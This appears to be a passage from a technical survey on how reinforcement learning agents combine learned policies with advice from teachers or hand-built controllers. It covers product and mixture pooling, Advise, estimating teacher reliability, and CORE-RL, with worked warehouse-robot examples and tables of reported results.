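π(a) ∝ π_L(a)^(1−β) π_E(a)^β

Combining two identical opinions now returns the same opinion, and the junction's numbers with β = 0.5 give (0.25, 0.64, 0.11). In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the choice between geometric pooling and the plain product depends on whether the sources share their information or hold it privately. The formal reason, given in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), is that when the exponents sum to one, new evidence that reaches both sources counts once, and updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

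Geometric pooling weakens the learned policy even where the advisor has no useful information. For example, uniform advice with β = 0.5 flattens a learned policy of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.43, 0.38, 0.19). To prevent this, the designer would have to set β to zero in every state that the advisor's rule does not cover. Leaving the learned policy at full strength and lowering only the exponent on the advice also avoids the problem, but makes the correction less exact.

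Averaging is harder to justify as a way to count evidence correctly. Dietrich and List argue that it can be justified "procedurally", as a fair way to give each party a say, but not "epistemically", as a sound way to pool what they know. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds, and two forecasters each all but rule out a different bed. Averaging gives the third bed a probability of 49.98 per cent, and geometric pooling gives it 94.6 per cent. The same work reports that geometric pooling has typically beaten averaging on real forecasts. But averaging has some advantages for an agent that, unlike a forecaster, has to explore.

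### Vetoes and persistent errors

A zero in the advice rules a move out under the product rule but not in a mixture. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". Lowering the exponent β does not soften the veto, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A move mistakenly given a zero therefore stays ruled out until β itself reaches zero.

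A move that has zero probability in the learned policy also stays at zero, whatever the advice. If the robot always takes the move with the highest value, its learned policy is (1, 0, 0), and multiplying by soft advice leaves it unchanged. The product rule therefore needs a learned policy that gives every useful move some probability.

The veto is an advantage where a move is dangerous. Suppose turning right takes the robot off the edge of a loading dock, and its learned policy π_L gives that move a probability of 0.1 while the advisor gives it zero. With an equal mixture, the robot still turns right 5 per cent of the time, so over 20 visits to the junction it has a 64 per cent chance of driving off at least once. A mixture reduces the probability of turning right to zero only where w = 1.

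The mixture's other weakness is that, with a fixed w, the robot never stops following bad advice. If the advice is a directive, the robot obeys it with probability at least w in every state, however sure it has become that another move is better. With soft advice, it takes action a with probability at least wπ_E(a). In the example, a robot that has learned with complete certainty to turn left still goes straight 40 per cent of the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Even with a weight of 0.1, a robot given a wrong directive at ten junctions in a row has only a 35 per cent chance of never obeying it. Under the product rule, a learned policy of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) is enough to bring the probability of going straight below one per cent.

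One variant of switching between policies avoids the floor. Najar and Chetouani describe agents that measure each policy's confidence as the gap between its two highest probabilities, then follow the more confident policy. At the junction, the advice has a gap of 0.7 and the learned policy only 0.1, so the robot goes straight. Once the learned policy reaches (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), its gap is 0.85 and the robot turns left.

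When some moves are unavailable, the result of averaging also depends on whether the designer deletes them before or after combining the policies. Suppose the robot has that last policy, the advice is unchanged, and a pallet blocks the left turn. If the designer deletes left from both policies, rescales them and then averages with w = 0.5, straight gets a probability of 0.69. Averaging first, then deleting left and rescaling, gives 0.85. Multiplying the policies gives 0.89 in either order.

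### Methods that average: control sharing and policy reuse

In *control sharing*, the agent lets the advisor choose the action with a set probability and otherwise chooses for itself. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, define it for a model of a human trainer's approval. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval with probability min(β, 1), so this is a mixture in which the advice is a directive and w = min(β, 1). The scale of the approval scores has no effect because only the top-rated action counts. However, the agent switches abruptly between two policies, which Knox and Stone warn can make its behaviour erratic and hard for a trainer to judge.

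They point out that control sharing is equivalent to an older method, *probabilistic policy reuse*, in which the advisor is a policy that the agent learned for a different task. In Fernández and Veloso's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and otherwise follows its new one, with some random exploration. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in an office of 24 by 21 cells within 100 steps. The robot received one point for reaching the goal, discounted by 5 per cent per step, and each run lasted 2,000 attempts. ψ started each attempt at 1 and fell by 5 per cent at each step.

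The result depended on which old policy the robot reused. When the old policy's goal was in the same room as the new goal, the average score passed 0.15 within 100 attempts and settled around 0.2. Without advice, a robot that always took its best-looking action reached almost 0.1. With policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch.

The low scores are consistent with the mixture's weakness. Because ψ returned to 1 at the start of each attempt, a misleading policy controlled about 20 steps of every 100-step attempt, from the first to the last. The scores also reflect reward that the robot missed while the old policy was in control, so they don't show that the robot's own learned policy was equally bad. Fernández and Veloso made use of the differences in score, which identified the most helpful old policy within 25 attempts.

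García and Fernández (2018) later applied the method to safety in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They report that it completely avoided undesirable situations in a helicopter-hovering task and a business-management problem without lowering final performance.

The mixture remains in use for simulated teachers. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), the student takes the teacher's action whenever it receives advice. The teacher responds with probability ρ and is right with probability ω. When it is wrong, it recommends the worst action. Wrong advice therefore makes the student take the worst action with probability ρ(1 − ω) at each step, however much the student has learned. With ρ = 0.5 and ω = 0.8, this happens on one step in ten on average.

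### Methods that add to values: action biasing and heuristic acceleration

Knox and Stone's *action biasing* adds a weighted prediction of the trainer's approval, βĤ(s,a), to the agent's value Q(s,a). It earned the most reward in their 2010 comparison. In their 2012 tests on Mountain Car and on balancing a pole, it did about as well as control sharing, but its weight β was much harder to guess. Predicted approval usually lay between −2 and 2, and the tasks gave a reward of −1 or +1 per step, yet the highest weights they used for live training were 100 and 200, compared with 2 and 1 for control sharing.

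*Heuristically accelerated Q-learning* applies the same idea to hand-written rules. In *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa have the agent make occasional random moves and otherwise choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ξH(s,a), where H is the bonus from the rule and ξ is the advice weight. (The general form also raises H to a power.) They prove that in deterministic tasks the values still converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, because the bonus never enters the learning update.

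They also bound the harm that a wrong rule can do. Suppose action a is best, but the bonus makes the agent choose b. Then b must have had the higher total, so

Q(a) − Q(b) ≤ ξ[H(b) − H(a)] ≤ ξ(h_max − h_min)

where h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest bonuses. If the warehouse rule pays a bonus of 1 and ξ = 0.5, a wrong choice costs at most half a point of value. The bound applies to one choice. If the robot loses half a point at every step, with γ = 0.9, the total can reach 5 points, or half a delivery.

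Bianchi and colleagues suggest using the agent's current values to make the bonus just large enough for the advised action to be chosen. The bonus equals the gap between the advised action's value and the highest value, plus a small margin η. If the values are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the advice is to take the first action, a margin of 0.01 gives a bonus of 0.21 and a total of 1.21. This removes the dependence on reward scale. However, if the agent recalculates the bonus at every step with ξ = 1, it always follows the advice except when exploring at random, regardless of what it has learned. With ξ = 0.5, the advised action has the highest total only when its value is within η of the best.

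The error bound becomes correspondingly weak. Bianchi and colleagues derive a worst case of (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) + η for ξ = 1, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. In their version of Mountain Car, with rewards from −10 to 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 101,000 points, although no two policies can differ by more than about 2,000 points.

The rule for Mountain Car was to push in the direction the car is already moving. The table gives the average over 30 training sessions of up to 500 attempts each. The versions marked λ also pass each correction back to earlier steps.

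| Algorithm | Steps in best solution, without rule | Steps in best solution, with rule | Seconds to find it, without rule | Seconds to find it, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 430 | 115 | 31 | 7 |
| SARSA(λ) | 171 | 119 | 41 | 4 |
| Q(λ) | 123 | 107 | 24 | 4 |

The gains are large, but the comparison doesn't include an agent that only follows the rule. The formula makes the car follow the rule almost everywhere, so much of the improvement may come from the quality of the rule rather than from combining it with learning. The pole-balancing test is better evidence because the bonus was a fixed 10 points in favour of moving the cart in the direction of the fall. Over 100 trials, the advised agent first kept the pole up for 500,000 steps on its 23rd attempt on average, compared with the 67th without advice. It needed 57 per cent as many steps to learn this. Its lead was statistically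 significant up to about the 50th attempt, after which the two agents performed similarly.

A large fixed bonus can bias an agent permanently, so methods that add advice to values usually shrink its weight over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, which applies advice at action selection and reduces its influence to zero. Under the stated conditions, the agent reaches an optimal policy even when the advice is misleading. Behboudian and colleagues developed the method after showing that the second value function of Harutyunyan and colleagues, described earlier as a way to turn any advice into a potential, can change the best policy.

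### Methods that multiply, and how to choose

The policy-shaping algorithm of Griffith and colleagues and the Actor-Advisor of Plisnier and colleagues both use the plain product, although Plisnier and colleagues call the result a "mixture". The probabilistic safety rules described in the previous section also use multiplication. Gaussian versions of the product exist for continuous commands such as speed.

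The table below matches the rules to common situations. The matches are based mostly on the algebra above, because experiments comparing the rules directly cover few tasks.

| Situation | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The advice draws on evidence that the agent does not have | Product | β = 1 |
| The advice repeats what the agent or another advisor already knows | Product | β below 1, or divide one full weight among the copies |
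| Some moves must never happen | Product | Zeros for those moves only |
| The rule covers only a few states | Product | Ones in all other states |
| The advisor names one action and is sometimes wrong | Mixture | Small w that shrinks to zero |
| The advisor is a complete policy from a similar task | Mixture (policy reuse) | Compare scores early and drop unhelpful policies |
| The agent always takes the action with the highest value | Value addition or mixture | Bonus no larger than the loss the designer will accept per choice |
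| The advisor gives scores in the same units as the reward | Value addition | Lower the bonus as τ falls |
| The scale of the rewards is unknown or may change | Product or mixture | No adjustment for scale |

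## Setting the advisor's weight from its error rate

An advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time should influence the agent more than one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The designer can adjust this influence through the exponent β in the product rule or the weight w in a mixture, but still has to choose the value. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, *Advise*, calculates the advisor's influence from one quantity, the probability that its feedback is correct.

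### From labels to probabilities

In Advise, a teacher watches the agent and sometimes labels the action it has just taken "right" or "wrong". The *likelihood*, L, is the probability that an action receives a label, and the *consistency*, C, is the probability that a label is correct. The algorithm needs an estimate of C but not of L, because it doesn't treat a missing label as feedback.

Suppose the warehouse robot has turned left at a junction several times and collected u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones for that move. If left is the best move there, each "right" label had a probability of C and each "wrong" label a probability of 1 − C, so the labels together had a probability proportional to C^u × (1−C)^v. If left is not the best move, the two exponents change places. Dividing the first expression by the second gives [C/(1−C)]^(u−v), so only the difference u − v matters. Griffith and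 colleagues call this difference Δ. Four "right" labels and two "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" labels alone. If left was as likely as not to be the best move before any labels arrived, Bayes' rule gives

P(left is best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ]

This formula treats each move separately, so several moves can be best at once. Advise makes the stronger assumption that every state has exactly one best action. A "right" label for turning left is then also evidence against going straight and turning right. The resulting feedback policy, π_F, serves as the advice policy:

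π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1−C)^(Σ_{j≠a} Δ(s,j))

The sum covers every action other than a. To simplify the expression, divide it by (1−C) raised to the sum of Δ over all the actions. That number is the same for every a, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled, and what remains is

π_F(s,a) ∝ [C/(1−C)]^Δ(s,a)

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this shorter form in their extension of Advise.

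With C = 0.8, each net "right" label multiplies a move's weight by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the moves left, straight and right have Δ = (2, 0, −1), their weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, and the feedback policy is about (0.93, 0.06, 0.01). With C = 0.55, the multiplier is only 1.22, and the same labels give (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Each label now changes the log-odds by 0.20 instead of 1.39, about a seventh as much. Lowering C from 0.8 to 0.55 therefore has the same effect as setting β to 0.145 in the product rule.

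Advise multiplies the feedback policy by the learned policy, which comes from Bayesian Q-learning. Suppose the learned policy at this junction is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which favours going straight. With C = 0.8, the labels outweigh the learned policy, and the robot turns left with probability 0.82. With C = 0.55, it still goes straight with probability 0.65. A teacher with C = 0.5 has no effect, because the multiplier is 1. Below 0.5, the multiplier is less than 1, so labelling a move "right" makes the robot less likely to choose it.

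Evidence also builds up more slowly when labels are unreliable. Each label on the best move raises its Δ by 2C − 1 on average, which is 0.6 at C = 0.8 and 0.1 at C = 0.55. Because each unit of Δ is weaker evidence at the lower C, evidence for the best move builds up about 41 times more slowly at C = 0.55 than at C = 0.8.

### Applying the formula to a written rule

Advise treats every label as a separate piece of evidence. A hand-written rule gives the same answer each time the robot returns to a junction, so the designer should count that answer only once per state. Counting it ten times with C = 0.8 would multiply the odds by 4^10, or more than a million.

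The designer can estimate the rule's accuracy, C, by checking it at junctions where the best move is known. Suppose it is right at 40 of 50 clear aisles, so C = 0.8. The rule names one move out of three. If its errors fall evenly on the other two, each of those is best 10 per cent of the time, so the odds in favour of the named move are 8 to 1 against either of them. A "right" label on a single move is less informative, giving odds of only 4 to 1 at the same accuracy. With n actions and evenly spread errors, the odds for the named move against any other are (n−1)C/(1−C).

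With only fifty junctions in the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rule's accuracy runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. The corresponding odds are between about 4 to 1 and 16 to 1.

### Tests in two small games

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in a Pac-Man game on a 5-by-5 grid, with two food pellets and one ghost, and in a Frogger game on a 4-by-4 grid, with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing and lost 1 for each step. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program simulated the teacher from those marks, so the researchers could set L and C exactly. Where a state had several best actions, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one, so that the assumption of a single best action held.

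The experiments compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and a plain reward bonus, all on top of the same Bayesian Q-learner. The scores below are the change in total reward relative to the unadvised learner, as a fraction of the maximum possible total, averaged over 300 attempts. A negative score means the advice did harm. The learning curves average 500 runs.

| Method | Perfect, Pac-Man | Perfect, Frogger | Inconsistent, Pac-Man | Inconsistent, Frogger | Infrequent, Pac-Man | Infrequent, Frogger | Moderate, Pac-Man | Moderate, Frogger |
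|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −2.87 | −0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward bonus | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.47 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Perfect feedback means L = 1.0 and C = 1.0, inconsistent feedback L = 1.0 and C = 0.55, infrequent feedback L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and moderate feedback L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. The original table swaps the settings for inconsistent and infrequent feedback, apparently by mistake, since the paper's text and learning curves use the settings given here.

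Advise scored highest in six of the eight cases and never fell noticeably below the unadvised learner. Control sharing scored −2.87 because it followed labels that were little better than chance. The teacher's weight for an action rose by 1 with each label on that action and fell by 0.001 at each step without one, and any weight of 1 or more gave the teacher full control. After ten labels on an action, the teacher would have kept full control for another 9,000 steps.

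In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, action biasing won by 0.25 to 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that giving the teacher's labels too much weight pushed the agent harder towards the goal, and that labels were frequent enough to keep this from doing harm.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because the researchers gave it the correct C in each case but kept the rival methods at settings tuned for perfect feedback. They then varied the size of the bonus in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 points beat the unadvised learner when feedback was moderate. With inconsistent feedback, the same bonus did far worse than that learner, and a bonus of zero did best. A designer who knew the feedback was that poor could have matched Advise by ignoring the feedback, but Advise handles both cases with one formula.

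Advise also worked in a larger game without new settings. The researchers expanded Frogger to a 6-by-6 grid with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, and ran 50,000 attempts with moderate feedback. Advise still learned faster than the unadvised agent, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Those methods reduced the weight of the advice at a rate chosen for the small game, so the advice lost its influence too early.

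### When the estimate of C is wrong

Griffith and colleagues also tested how Advise performs when its estimate of C is wrong. The true value was 0.8, with L = 0.5, and they set the estimate to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. At 0.55 the labels were almost useless, as the formula predicts. In both games, the agent learned faster with an estimate of 1.0 than with the correct one.

The likely reason is that the formula gives the correct probability that each action is best, but an agent that draws its actions from those probabilities keeps trying the less likely ones. If the best action has Δ = 2 and two others have Δ = 0, the agent chooses the best action with probability 0.89 when C is estimated at 0.8, and 0.99 when it is estimated at 0.95. The higher estimate helps when labels are plentiful, because correct labels then usually outnumber wrong ones. The majority of five labels with C = 0.8 is correct 94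 per cent of the time.

Overestimating the teacher's accuracy does harm when labels are rare. Suppose the teacher's first label on the best of three moves is a mistaken "wrong", and the robot has learned nothing yet. If the robot estimates the teacher's accuracy at 0.8, it still makes that move on one visit in nine, but at 0.99 it does so on only one visit in 200. If the teacher labels a tenth of the robot's actions, the higher estimate means a second label for that move arrives only about once in 2,000 visits. The robot also gets almost no experience of the move's reward.

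In the full version of their paper, Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of C, wording that a reviewer had suggested, but they recommend an estimate as close to the true value as possible in a shorter version.

Later evidence favours caution. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) varied an advisor's quality in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot decides which rocks on a grid are worth collecting. The advisor suggested each action with probability proportional to exp(λQ), so a higher λ meant better suggestions. An agent without advice averaged 21.6 points.

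| True quality of the advisor | Agent assumes λ = 1 | Agent assumes λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (λ = 1) | 23.6 | 15.0 |
| Good (λ = 5) | 26.9 | 27.9 |

The agents lost 1 point when they underrated the good advisor and 8.6 when they overrated the poor one. The gap was smaller in two other tasks, but in the same direction. These agents planned with a complete model of the task instead of learning by trial and error, so the losses may differ in size for an agent that learns. There is a similar danger in *reward learning*, in which a program infers what people want from their choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports "dire effects" from overestimating how rational those people are.

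An agent that follows its advisor without considering reliability in effect assumes that C = 1. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), an advised agent did about as well as an unadvised one when the consistency of the advice was 0.8, and about as well as a correctly advised one when it was 0.95. In a pilot experiment in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026), average returns were 0.85 with fully reliable advice, 0.52 at a reliability of 0.75, 0.19 at 0.5 and −0.15 at 0.25, compared with 0.18 for an agent that never asked for advice. The return was also 0.18 when the advice was always wrong, which is hard to explain. The pilot gives no uncertainty estimates for these averages.

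For a designer who is unsure of C, a low estimate is therefore the safer choice unless each state will receive many independent labels.

### Whether counted labels are values after all

Griffith and colleagues say that Advise never converts feedback into rewards or values. A reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS) objected that counting the labels to obtain Δ is such a conversion. The researchers replied that Δ only determines how likely an action is to be best and never enters the learner's own values.

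The algebra supports part of the objection. The simplified formula can be written as

π_F(s,a) ∝ exp(Δ(s,a) × log[C/(1−C)])

which is a softmax with Δ in place of Q. For a softmax learner with temperature τ, the product rule therefore amounts to value addition with a bonus of τΔ log[C/(1−C)]. With C = 0.8 and τ = 1, every net "right" label adds 1.39 points.

This bonus still differs from a reward because the agent never stores it in Q, and because C and τ determine its size. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* accordingly classifies policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy, separate from methods that add to the reward.

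Another reviewer pointed out that animal trainers deliberately give misleading approval early in training, a problem that C does not solve. They reward a rat first for approaching a chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The researchers answered that such feedback guides exploration and that the learned policy takes over when the feedback stops. But Advise keeps old labels, so with C = 0.8, ten "right" labels from early training still favour the early behaviour by about a million to one. The learned policy has to favour another action by more than that to override them.

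### Estimating C during learning

A designer often cannot measure C in advance. The labels alone may not be enough to estimate it, since a teacher who approves of a move six times out of eight could be mostly right about a good move or mostly wrong about a bad one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about models of human choice, where the person's precision cannot be identified without a known reward for calibration. An agent that also earns reward can use its own experience for this calibration.

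Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, use that experience to estimate C. A related method appeared earlier in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019). For each action, the agent alternates between two steps:

1. It combines its learned policy with the labels, using the current estimate of C, to get the probability P that the action is best.
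2. It re-estimates C as the expected share of correct labels, [P × (number of "right" labels) + (1 − P) × (number of "wrong" labels)] / (all labels).

With six "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, P = 0.9 gives C = 0.7, while P = 0.1 gives C = 0.3. The agent starts from C = 0.5 and repeats the steps until the estimate settles. It then averages the results over the states it visits, giving more weight to states with more labels and larger learned values.

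The researchers tested this on the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each labelled a fifth of the actions. Over 200 runs of 2,000 attempts, the estimated consistencies converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. In tests with a single teacher, one with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the labels. When the agent assumed 0.8 for a teacher whose labels were mostly wrong, it performed much worse.

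Erskine and colleagues replace the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is. In Pac-Man, their agent did well whether the true value of C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while an agent that always assumed 0.8 did poorly whenever that was wrong. The best result came from assuming 0.8 when it was correct, so a designer who knows C should supply it.

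The initial estimate of a teacher's consistency also matters. In their main grid experiments, Erskine and colleagues started every teacher's estimate from a distribution with a mean of 0.9 and the weight of 100 previous labels. A teacher whose true consistency is 0.3 would need to give about 200 labels to bring the estimate down to 0.5, even if the agent already knew the best moves. Until then, the agent would follow labels that it should reverse. Yamagata and colleagues' starting value of 0.5 avoids this, but it makes the agent ignore good teachers early on, when their help is most useful.

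Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which actions to submit for labelling. After each attempt, it picks the actions about which it is least certain whether they are best. Their most realistic test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The agent chose insulin doses, and five simulated teachers with consistencies from 0.3 to 0.9 gave feedback about 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range during training.

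| Virtual patient | No feedback | Labels on random actions | Labels on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having any feedback. Choosing the questions carefully helped more on grids where every successful route passes through a few critical states than in a taxi game with many good routes, where it hardly helped.

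An advisor's reliability can also change, for instance when a person gets tired. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent assigns a probability to each of five possible levels of advisor quality and updates these probabilities after each suggestion. In RockSample, with an advisor of constant quality, it scored within 0.1 points of an agent that was given the true level. A second version assumes a 5 per cent chance at every step that the quality has changed. In Tag, a pursuit game, this version recovered sooner than the first when a good advisor became a poor one, but its estimate of the advisor's quality was less precise.

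Such an agent can also stop asking for advice. When the advisor in Tag gave random suggestions, an agent that assumed the advice was good asked for it 21.6 times per attempt and scored −15.0, compared with −10.8 with no advice. The agent that assumed the advice had a constant but unknown quality asked 0.33 times per attempt and scored −11.3. However, these agents need to know the value of every action before they can judge a suggestion, and a learner does not know those values at the start.

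### Feedback in states that never recur

Advise keeps a separate count for each action in each state. A robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every Δ is zero and the labels have little effect. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network that predicts the probability y that each action is best in a given state. They call the method Deep Policy Shaping.

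The network has to learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, so Wei and colleagues build C into its training loss. If the network predicts y, the probability of a "right" label is yC + (1−y)(1−C), and the probability of a "wrong" one is y(1−C) + (1−y)C. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the teacher gave. For example, if C = 0.75 and the network predicts y = 0.9, a "wrong" label has a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3, for a loss of 1.2. If every label were assumed correct, the loss would be 2.3 and would grow without limit as y approached 1, whereas with C = 0.75 it never exceeds 1.39. With C = 0.5 the loss is the same for every prediction, so the network learns nothing from the labels.

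The loss makes contradictory labels less damaging but does not prevent overconfidence. After one "right" label, Advise's formula for a single action gives a probability of C, while the prediction with the lowest loss is y = 1. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues average several networks that share their lower layers, and they confine the predictions to a band around 0.5 that narrows over time until the advice becomes neutral. The agent multiplies the predictions by its learned policy, as in Advise.

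The test task was Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed arm has to touch a target. The learner was a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates Q with a neural network. The teacher was a trained agent that gave about 1,000 labels during the first 10,000 steps. The main comparison was with DQN-TAMER, which adds predicted approval to the Q-values. The table shows the gain in cumulative performance (the area under the learning curve) over the unadvised DQN. The tuned results use the best of ten settings, and the untuned results average 100 settings chosen at random.

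| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, tuned | DQN-TAMER, tuned | Deep Policy Shaping, untuned | DQN-TAMER, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

With 75 per cent correct labels, the tuned version of Deep Policy Shaping beat both the unadvised agent and DQN-TAMER by statistically significant margins. With 60 per cent correct labels, none of its differences from either was significant. The untuned results are more relevant to a designer who cannot repeat the training with a live teacher. Without tuning, the method gave a significant gain only when every label was correct. Deep Policy Shaping also received the true value of C in every test.

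Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, generalise advice to similar situations. Their agent stores each piece of advice with a compressed description of the last 16 states and reuses it when a new description is close enough. On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent reused advice about 120,000 times, while a memory that required exact matches never reused any. Learning was faster at first, but when the agent accepted looser matches, it kept reusing advice that no longer suited the situation, and its performance did not stabilise. The method has no counterpart to C, and it remained sensitive to errors when the advisor's accuracy fell from 100 to 90 per cent.

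## Combining a hand-built controller with continuous learned commands

So far the warehouse robot has chosen among three moves. Its wheels, however, take a steering command, which can be any number from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). No list can hold a separate probability for every number in that range, so the learned policy becomes a *probability density*, a curve whose area over a range of commands is the probability of picking a command in that range. Most methods use a Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (called the spread below).

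The advisor is also now a hand-built controller, of the kind engineers have long written to keep a vehicle on a line or move an arm to a point. A controller used this way is called a *control prior*. It returns a single command, say 0.3, with no probabilities attached. The product rule can't use this output directly, because a single command would override whatever the robot has learned. The mixture rule still works, but the robot would jerk between two steering angles as it switched between the controller's command and the learned one.

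Because commands are numbers, the robot can also average the controller's command with the learned one, or add the two together. The designer can instead give the controller's command a spread, which makes it a bell curve, and multiply that curve by the learned policy's.

### Averaging the commands

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, take the average. Their method, CORE-RL, executes the command

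u = (u_L + λu_prior) / (1 + λ)

where u_L is a command drawn from the learned policy, u_prior is the controller's command, and λ is the advice weight, which can be any number from zero up. With λ = 1 the two count equally, and with λ = 4 the controller supplies four fifths of the command.

The controller's share, λ/(1+λ), resembles the w of the mixture rule but has a different effect. If the controller outputs 1 and the learned command is −1, a mixture turns the robot hard one way or the other. The average with λ = 1 is zero, so the robot drives straight ahead, which neither command would make it do. The average is more like the product rule. Cheng and colleagues show that it is the mean of a product of two Gaussians, one centred on each command, where the learned command's Gaussian has λ times the variance of the controller's.

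The method is meant to make training more dependable. One run of a learning algorithm can succeed and another fail only because their random starting values differ. Averaging multiplies the learned part of the command by 1/(1+λ), which multiplies its variance by the square of that factor. The controller is the same in every run and adds no variance, so the variance between runs is also multiplied by 1/(1+λ)². With λ = 4, it falls to 1/25 of what it was. This calculation covers the commands, not the reward, and only for a single learning update with the learning rate and the variance of the gradient held fixed. Lower variance does not guarantee better learning, since a robot that always followed the controller would have no variance between runs but would never improve.

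### The bias bound and what it covers

The price of lower variance is advice bias. Cheng and colleagues measure it by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of commands. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no command in common. If D_sub is the distance between the controller and the best policy, they conclude that after learning has converged, the distance between the combined policy and the best policy is at most

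λ/(1+λ) × D_sub

The proof in their Appendix B uses the combined policy π_L/(1+λ) + λπ_prior/(1+λ). This is the mixture rule, which averages probabilities, whereas CORE-RL averages commands. Suppose the best command is 0, the robot has learned it exactly, and the controller outputs 1. With λ = 4, a mixture executes 0 a fifth of the time, so its distance from the best policy is 0.8, which the bound allows. Averaging the commands gives 0.8 every time, which never matches the best command, so the distance is 1 and the bound fails.

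Total variation also doesn't distinguish a good controller from a bad one here. A controller whose commands are always off by 0.01 has no command in common with the best policy, so its D_sub is 1, the same as for a controller that steers the wrong way. The proof also assumes that the learner ends up with the policy it would have found without a controller. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a learner that accounts for the controller could only do better, but more reward doesn't guarantee a smaller distance.

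The factor λ/(1+λ) does hold for the commands themselves. If the robot learns the best command u\* and then averages it with the controller's command, the result differs from u\* by λ/(1+λ) times the controller's error. With u\* = 0.2, u_prior = 1 and λ = 4, the robot executes 0.84, an error of 0.64.

The robot can do better by overcompensating, if its learning update lets it detect how the controller changes the executed command. To execute u\*, it has to output (1+λ)u\* − λu_prior. With λ = 4 and a controller that outputs 1, it can cancel the controller's error by outputting −0.5 if the best command is 0.7. But the learned command also has to lie between −1 and 1, so the robot can only execute commands between (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6 and (1 + 4)/5 = 1. No amount of training will let it drive straight ahead or turn left when the controller outputs 1. If the best command is 0.2, it would need to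 output −3, so the closest it can get is 0.6.

The executed command always lies in a band of width 2/(1+λ), and the controller sets the band's position. Before training, a designer can check whether the band for a given λ still contains the right command in states where the controller is likely to be wrong.

### Setting the weight from prediction errors

A fixed λ treats the robot as equally unreliable everywhere and at all times. Cheng and colleagues therefore also propose a weight that depends on how well the agent predicts its own returns. The measure is the bracket from the learning update, δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), and the weight is

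λ = λ_max (1 − exp(−C|δ|))

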